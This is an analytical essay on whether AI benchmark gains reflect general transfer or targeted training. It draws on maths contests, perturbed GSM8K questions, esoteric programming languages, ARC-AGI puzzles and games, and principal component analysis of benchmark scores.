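Models released before a contest provide cleaner evidence because they can't have trained on its questions. On HMMT 2025, models from before September 2024, such as GPT-4o, scored less than 10%. o1 and later reasoning models scored much higher, including some released before the contest. Memorisation therefore can't fully explain the improvement, but heavy practice could, because the improvement came when developers began using RL on maths problems.

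Old contest questions are easy to find online, and Balunovic and colleagues say that developers often train on them. A new question may also resemble an old one. The researchers found eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in a similar form, mostly the easier ones. Human contestants also practise on past papers, and we don't usually accuse them of memorising the answers. But we wouldn't infer from a student's contest result that they could build a financial model.

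Models did much worse when they had to write proofs. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5 earned 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal, although it could write 32 proofs for each problem and choose the best. One judge estimated that models would have scored below 10% without this selection. The targeted-training view would predict this weakness, since RL on maths has usually rewarded correct final answers. However, Olympiad problems are also much harder than AIME problems, and experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the same Olympiad.

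Programming tests can use new questions in the same way. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems, and MathArena includes recent ones from Project Euler, a website whose mathematical puzzles usually require a computer program. Models could run code up to 20 times per Project Euler problem.

| Model | Average on four maths contests | Recent Project Euler problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 55.0% |
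| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 16.3% |

The last two models trailed GPT-5 by 11 to 14 points on the contests, but by about 40 points on Project Euler. A good contest score was therefore a poor guide to performance on a related task, as the targeted-training view would predict. But the comparison covers only 20 Project Euler problems, and harder questions can turn small differences between models into large ones.

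Balunovic and colleagues warned that models might solve nearly all final-answer contest questions as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena has since expanded. It now includes the 2026 editions of AIME and HMMT, along with 103 research-level questions with a final answer and 41 that require a formal proof that software can check. The research-level questions all date from January to April 2026, and they should test transfer better than another school contest would because developers have far fewer similar questions to train on.

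### Changing the numbers or adding a sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each one with 50 sets of new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and others with an irrelevant sentence. They tested 25 models, including these five:

| Score (%) | Original | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
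|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered most scores, but often by only a few points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination may have raised the original scores, and that models match questions to similar ones from training instead of reasoning formally.

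The small drops may be partly due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact, but Ivanova and colleagues objected that it is also an estimate. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. A drop of 4 or 5 points could easily be noise. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

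Extra conditions make a question harder for anyone. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25% discount if the bill is over $10, so an hour costs ($6 + $7.50 + $10.50) × 0.75 = $18. A model can get this wrong simply because it has more chances to make a mistake.

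Mirzadeh and colleagues found better evidence of limited transfer when they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on other questions with one extra condition but got worse on those with two. However, this experiment used only one small model, and Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning on longer arithmetic stories could improve performance on still longer ones.

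The irrelevant sentence lowered the score of every model in the table by much too much to be noise. Giving models eight worked versions of the same question, without the extra sentence, often made little difference. School maths questions rarely include information that the solver doesn't need, so a model trained on them might well learn to use every piece of information in a question.

Some of these questions might also mislead people. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The right answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39. A person might do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason.

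All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may not make the same mistakes. New numbers already had almost no effect on the strongest models, and o1-preview also handled extra conditions.

### Changing the rules

Changing the numbers in a question doesn't change the method needed to solve it, so a model that has practised the method thoroughly should still succeed. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues instead changed the rules of 11 tasks. They argued that a model that had learned a general method should do about as well under different but equally difficult rules. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when it reasoned step by step.

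| Task | Changed rule | Usual score (%) | Score after the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting what a Python program returns | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting positions | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a group of cards in the game SET | Two cards must have the same number and the third a different one | 100.0 | 61.0 |
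| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

The chess result is close to the 50% that guessing would give. GPT-4 did well on simpler questions about the changed rules, so it had generally understood them. For example, it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, and it always gave the correct starting positions of the knights and bishops.

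Wu and colleagues admit that the changes may have made some tasks harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, for example. But sums in base 8 should then be harder still, yet GPT-4 scored 60.2% on them. Base 8 is common in computing, so GPT-4 had probably seen more of it in training. After one worked example, its score rose to 97.3% in base 8 but only 48.1% in base 9. Familiarity explains this pattern more easily than difficulty does.

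GPT-4 improved a good deal with more examples, scoring 88.4% in base 9 with 16 in the prompt and no change to its weights. The transfer view predicts that a few examples will often be enough, and here they nearly were. Models that did better under the usual rules also tended to do better under the changed ones, which suggests that at least part of the skill was general. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

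People might also do worse under changed rules. Most of us would add more slowly and make more mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues suggest that people could overcome this with enough time, but they did not test this. Without a human comparison, a drop in a model's score shows that its skill depends on familiar conditions, but not that it depends on them more than human skill does.

### Unfamiliar programming languages

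In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on programming languages that differ from Python much more than a version with lists that start at 1 does. Programmers invented these languages largely as jokes or puzzles. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked for solutions in five of the languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and add or subtract one. To print the letter A, a program has to raise a cell to 65, the letter's code.

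Developers have almost no commercial reason to train models on these languages, and there is little code to learn from. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like plays.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the unfamiliar languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, although the prompt included full documentation. GPT-5.4 got this score in Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, when it could revise its program up to five times after seeing the results. All nine problems it solved were in the easiest quarter of the test. No model solved any problems in Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

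Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap mainly to a lack of training data, but they also note that these languages are difficult by design. Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because in their figures Befunge-98 had the highest scores despite having fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace (86 against 125) and far fewer than Brainfuck. A skilled Python programmer with only a manual might also struggle to write a correct Brainfuck program in a few attempts.

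A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave problems in four of the languages to six coding agents, which could edit files, run programs and test their work before submitting it. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, reports the average scores:

| Agent's model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% |
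| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 had gone from solving at most 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages to solving nearly all of them, without further training. Its scores on the first test greatly understated what it could do with better tools. But tools alone were not always enough. The researchers report on the EsoLang-Bench website that earlier agents with access to interpreters reached only 13.8% in Brainfuck.

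*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports that the strongest agents often wrote programs in a familiar language to generate code in the unfamiliar one, then tested the output and corrected those programs. When the researchers prohibited this, the agents did much worse in Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

This is good evidence of transfer, since developers probably have little reason to pay for extensive training in Brainfuck. But the agents succeeded by turning the unfamiliar task into writing and debugging ordinary code, which developers train models heavily to do. If a model can do this in other fields, expensive training in one skill could help with many tasks that the developer never considered. This approach would work less well where there is no quick way to test the result, as there is for a computer program.

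The strategy was also hard to pass on to other agents. Written advice did little to help them. Working helper code improved the middling agents, but the weakest still failed.

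## Puzzles and games designed to be unfamiliar

Brainfuck is unfamiliar to language models because few people write it. Other researchers invent tasks that nobody has seen before and try to make them easy for people, so that a model's failure can't simply mean the task is hard. The best known are the ARC-AGI tests, which began with puzzles Chollet published in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he and Mike Knoop founded, has since added a harder set of puzzles and a collection of small video games.

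Between March and September 2026, the best AI score on the games rose from 0.50% to 62.7%. With software that helps the model retain what it has worked out, the best score reached 99.9%. Such a fast rise could come from better general reasoning or from heavy training on similar games.

### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see coloured squares, but language models usually receive a number for each colour. In this made-up pair, 0 is the background, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

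```
Before          After
0 3 3 3 0       0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0       0 3 6 3 0
0 3 3 3 0       0 3 3 3 0
```

A second pair might show that a green outline with a gap stays empty. The rule would be to fill closed green shapes with magenta, and the solver might have to apply it to a grid with five shapes of various sizes. This takes no knowledge beyond ideas like "object" and "inside". The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorising this one wouldn't help.

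The foundation recounts the early results in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the games. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best result, 53.5%, came from test-time training, in which a model trains briefly on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Reasoning models then did much better, and by November 2026 the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 98.5%.

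ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take several steps of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds for each, compared with 30 for the first set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without training. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, but GPT-6 reached 95.0% in September 2026.

The foundation publishes some puzzles so that people can learn the format, and keeps others for official scores. It tests commercial models on a semi-private set. These questions pass through the developers' servers, which creates a small risk of leaks. It reserves a fully private set for its competitions and shares it with very few partners.

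A developer who can't see the hidden answers can still train on similar puzzles, which a computer can easily make. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a hidden one would probably resemble something the model had practised. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition openly used synthetic puzzles, along with test-time training, in a model with only 4 billion parameters. The foundation believes that frontier models have also had this kind of training, "either incidentally or intentionally".

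### Gemini and the colour code

One piece of evidence for this belief comes from the foundation's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. In its reasoning on one puzzle, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", even though the prompt had not mentioned ARC-AGI or explained which number stood for which colour.

The number 3 has no inherent connection to green, and a model guessing from the ten colours would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. The model almost certainly learned the code in training and recognised the type of puzzle from the layout of the numbers alone. The foundation concludes that ARC-AGI data are well represented in the model.

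This is strong evidence of familiarity with the format, but not of access to the hidden answers. The public puzzles use the same colour code, so a model could learn it without seeing any private puzzles. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help anyone decide whether to fill a closed shape, copy it or turn it upside down.

We also can't tell how much practice the model had. Its pre-training text may have included the public puzzles and some code for displaying them, or Google may have trained it with RL on millions of synthetic puzzles. Either would explain the colours, but only the second would be expensive targeted training.

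### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The available actions differ between games. Nobody tells the player what the actions do or how to win.

One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player might begin by pressing keys to find out which shape they control and where it can go. They then have to learn what happens when they meet a guard, and predict where the patrols will move. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra approached this game when it could run code. It wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added one for combat, one for patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what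 it saw.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and even conventions such as green for "go". They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as separate solutions to both.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%.

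Scores depend on how few actions the player needs. The score for a completed level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished the level, and $a$ is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%. It can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that matched people on the first level of four games, and finished nothing else in a set of 55, would score about 0.5%.

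The foundation published 25 games and divided the rest equally between a semi-private and a fully private set. The public games are easier, and the private ones mostly work differently. This should limit the benefit of practising on the public games.

Early experiments suggest that it does. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on other public games that the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation doesn't put public scores on its official leaderboard, because anyone can prepare for those games. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

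### The rise in 2026

This table gives official results on the semi-private games. The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Model | Tested in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and announces a new prompt that invites models to carry information forward from turn to turn. The comparison is not completely even, because ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models with it, as this would have cost about $40,000. But the new prompt is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

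The official setup, now called the Standard harness, passes on any notes the model writes but discards its private reasoning after every action. In September, ARC Prize also tested Astra with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the memory features OpenAI built for its models. This harness keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next, and uses "compaction" to summarise the history when it would otherwise exceed the model's memory.

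| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered.

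The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared, came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still an enormous improvement.

By late November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not show which harness each result used. Its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the newer scores may also come from harnesses with better memory.

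Some models on the same list scored high on the grid puzzles but low on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on the games. If these models had learned a general ability to discover rules, we would expect them to do better on the games. Poor memory could explain part of the gap, since a player has to remember many turns of a game but can see a whole puzzle at once.

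### Memory or training

OpenAI investigated Sol's low score and found that memory had a large effect on it. The official harness did not keep Sol's reasoning between actions, so Sol had to work out each game afresh every time it acted. The harness also dropped the oldest actions once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same setup for every model to keep the comparison fair.

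More elaborate software helped even more. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that Sol scored 85.1% on the public games using a harness that let it build a working model of each game in code and store what it learned.

These gains required no new training, so a low score in March did not always mean that a model lacked the ability. This fits the transfer view, but training also affects the scores. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions they were not trained for, and they do much worse. Memory features also can't explain why Astra scored eight times as much as Sol when both used the Standard harness.

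### Practice on similar games

Astra could have memorised the public games, which would matter when interpreting its results on them. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after these games and may have been trained on material about them. Hiding a game's name would not solve the problem, because a model could still recognise the game from how it looks or responds.

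But the official scores come from hidden games with mostly different mechanics. ARC Prize says one prize winner in its 2026 competition found that results on public games did not reliably predict results on hidden ones. Memorising 25 public games therefore probably contributed little to Astra's score. A leak from the semi-private set would be more serious, but ARC Prize considers that risk small.

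Practice on synthetic games is much harder to rule out. A computer can run games like these quickly and detect when the player wins, so they would make good RL environments. The foundation calls such practice "domain-specific overfitting" and says its official leaderboard will discount the effect as far as possible. It can refuse to list a harness built for the benchmark, but it has no way to inspect a commercial model's training data.

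The best outside evidence concerns Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says that Anthropic has not explained the model's jump to 30.16%, and suggests training on similar puzzles as a plausible factor. It adds that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. That timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) introduced three of the games in July 2025, well before developers released the models that scored below 1%.

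Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private collection of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, but by far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. A large general improvement at unfamiliar games should have produced similar gains on both. Its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically level with those of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

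Ning said that this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite doing far worse overall. Kamradt is right that one game proves little, but the smaller gain across Witness as a whole suggests that some of the improvement was specific to ARC-AGI-3 or games much like it. However, Witness may be harder to improve on. Ning also agreed that the model's gains extended beyond one benchmark.

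### Better reasoning

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's result to stronger logical reasoning. The model turned some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being asked. Astra went further and invented its own shorthand. In one game with coloured parts that changed length, its notes included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each instruction identified a colour.

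Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Blind trial and error would have taken many more actions. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Kamradt calls the model "a meaningful step change" in both solving new environments and learning them efficiently.

This is good evidence that Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen, but weaker evidence about where that skill came from. A model trained with RL on 10,000 synthetic games might also write compact notes and waste few moves, because the training would have rewarded both.

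Earlier models could already do some of the necessary reasoning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that use short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, although its preview version had scored only 0.40% on the official games. The text versions were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. Still, the result suggests that much of the difficulty was in reading and remembering large grids.

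*ARC-AGI-3* argues against this, noting that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game through the same interface once it had the Duke harness. But that harness let the model search its history with Python and extract what it needed, which may have solved the same problem that the text versions avoided. If reading grids was the main obstacle, a developer could have raised scores substantially with fairly narrow training.

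Neither OpenAI's July post nor ARC Prize's analysis of Astra says whether OpenAI trained its models on games of this type, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% came from practice and how much from better general reasoning. Both probably contributed. Even a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would have to discover the rules of each hidden game, which is more than a new spreadsheet task in a familiar format requires. But if Astra learned through such practice, its success may not extend far beyond small grid games.

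The foundation has changed its position. In March it argued that models "remain bound to task-specific training" and could automate a field only if they contained extensive knowledge of it and received exact feedback on their answers. In September it called Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, though it did not claim that the model had human-level general intelligence.

### Video games that a model has not seen

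In a 2026 paper, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues took a position closer to the foundation's earlier one. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes their claim that a language model will meet "almost certain failure" in a game it has not seen.

NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* gives reasons why three kinds of AI system struggle with new games. Programs that learn by reinforcement learning play one game millions of times, and may fail if someone changes the game's colours. Planning programs, such as those for chess, are more general but need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models are trained mostly on text rather than on sequences of game states and actions. When they do well at a famous game, it is often because someone has written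 software to help them with that game.

Togelius and his colleagues explain AI's success at programming in the same way. They describe coding as a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback, and say that models have mastered it through extensive training. People, in contrast, bring years of experience with objects and goals to any new game. According to Popular Science, an RL system may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game. A person usually understands even completely new mechanics in under ten hours.

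Other results from early 2026 supported their pessimism. *AI GameStore* (2026) tested models on 100 games based on popular titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, an online game shop. On most of the games, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average.

The claim of almost certain failure is now out of date, at least for simple games. Astra solved nearly all the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games without game-specific software. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game* describes a smaller example, a private game with ten rooms, three keys and a rotating room that the player turns with a crank. The game was created in April 2026, and Opus 5 was the first model to finish it. OpenAI also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. That is weaker evidence of transfer, because the model had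 also beaten the original Slay the Spire, and practising or reading about the first game would help with the second.

None of these results meets the standard that Togelius and his colleagues propose. They want one system to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, with no training on those games and no more playing time than a person would need. ARC-AGI-3 is much easier. Its games are turn-based and deterministic, each has a fixed goal, and people finish most of them within minutes. Many commercial games require fast reactions and tens of hours of play. In an open-world game such as Red Dead Redemption, it isn't clear what winning means.

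The proposed test would also be hard to run fairly. Players write guides to popular games and post videos of them, so a new model's training data would probably include advice on most of the top 100. Researchers would have to use games released after training ended and leave out sequels.

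## Patterns across many benchmarks

A single test covers only one kind of task, so researchers can also compare the scores of many models on many tests. If abilities transfer, a model that is better at maths should usually be better at law and at using a computer too, and one underlying factor should account for much of the variation in scores. If every ability needs its own training, each model's strengths should instead depend on which abilities its developer trained.

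Scores on different benchmarks mostly rise together. This is weaker evidence for transfer than it seems, because developers who trained their models for all the tasks at once would produce much the same pattern.

### How to find a common factor

Principal component analysis is a standard way to look for an underlying factor. These made-up scores show how it works:

| Model | Maths | Law | Computer use | Average |
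|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

The average on each test is 50. To measure the total variation, we square each score's distance from 50 and add the results, which gives 1,700. If we used each model's average to guess all three of its scores, eight of the 12 guesses would be wrong by 5 points, and the squared errors would add up to 8 × 25 = 200. The models' averages therefore account for 1,500 of the 1,700, or 88% of the variation.

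The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. Here it gives the three tests equal weight, so it amounts to the average. The second component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible while being uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the maths score minus the computer use score. Models A and D are 10 points better at maths than at computer use, and B and C are 10 points worse. This difference accounts for the other 12% of the variation. If B and C came from the same company, we might guess that it cared more about computer use.

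### One large component and one that looks like Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this kind of analysis to real data. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with scores on at least eight of them. Nobody runs every model on every benchmark, so the analysis estimates each missing score from the five most similar models.

The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The largest was 0.30, for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The 12 benchmarks with the most weight made up 80% of the total, and each had a weight of at least 0.19. A model that did well on one benchmark therefore tended to do well on the others. The estimated scores may have exaggerated this a little, because they are based on the assumption that models that are similar on some tests are similar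 on the rest.

To see which other components were more than noise, Epoch AI compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the second stood out, and it was borderline. Epoch AI gives no percentage for it. Models that scored high on this component were good at operating computers and completing multi-step tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

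Epoch AI also produces a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks at the time of this analysis. The index assumes that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and that a logistic curve connects a model's general capability to its expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(c-d)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's index value, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $s$ is its slope. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an index value of 145 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 155 should score 88%. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties from models tested on several of the same benchmarks. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the scale, which has no maximum.

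The index measures how well a model does across many benchmarks, so an excellent but highly specialised model can score low. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, and the distance between two index values likewise depends on the assumptions behind the scale.

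Even without these assumptions, benchmarks rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If skills were largely separate, we would expect a much bigger gap.

Some of the correlation between benchmark scores comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, though neither causes the other.

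### Training for everything at once

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers must do separate work for each ability, and they do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

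The made-up table is consistent with either explanation. Models A to D might be successive releases, each with better general reasoning than the last, or their developers might have bought more training tasks in maths, law and computer use every year. The first component would account for 88% of the variation in both cases.

Developers have a strong incentive to prepare for benchmarks. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical analysis of how they compete, proves that current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium. This means that however developers train their models, at least one of them could gain by changing its approach while the others keep theirs.

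Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. If improving a model at one task improved it equally at all others, a company's priorities would not produce this pattern in its scores. But the component is small and barely distinguishable from noise, so it suggests only that transfer has limits. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data to be stronger evidence, but notes that such training might also generalise very well.

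### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can learn more by training models further than by only comparing finished ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know why newer models did better on benchmarks than older ones with the same pre-training compute. They studied 56 open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023 because, around then, developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pre-training data.

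For the same compute, the newer models scored on average 7 percentage points higher than the older ones on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. Scores still rose with compute after the fine-tuning, so the models had not all simply reached the same ceiling.

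They also ran the experiment in reverse, fine-tuning only the older models. The fine-tuned models outperformed their original versions by about as much as the newer models had outperformed the older ones. Further fine-tuning of both versions removed this advantage.

Newer models' advantage on MMLU probably doesn't come from memorised questions. The researchers tested models on HellaSwag, which covers common sense, and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. In the usual version of these tests, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models did no better than older ones in this version. They did much better when the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, and their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options. The newer models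 had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily know more.

This supports the targeted-training view, but the trained skill did transfer narrowly, to other tests in the same format. Training on the MMLU material also removed the gap on the multiple-choice versions of HellaSwag and ARC Challenge.

The study compares models with equal compute, so it doesn't show that larger models are better only because of practice. The result may also depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel object that the MMLU practice material is mostly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests general knowledge. They add that the same model can perform quite differently after fine-tuning on different sets of reasoning examples.

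Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to the common factor. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks.

| | Models as released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
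| Variance on the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |
| Average agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that two benchmarks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that the benchmarks rank 76% of pairs in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Even the two maths benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 before the practice, compared with 0.84 afterwards.

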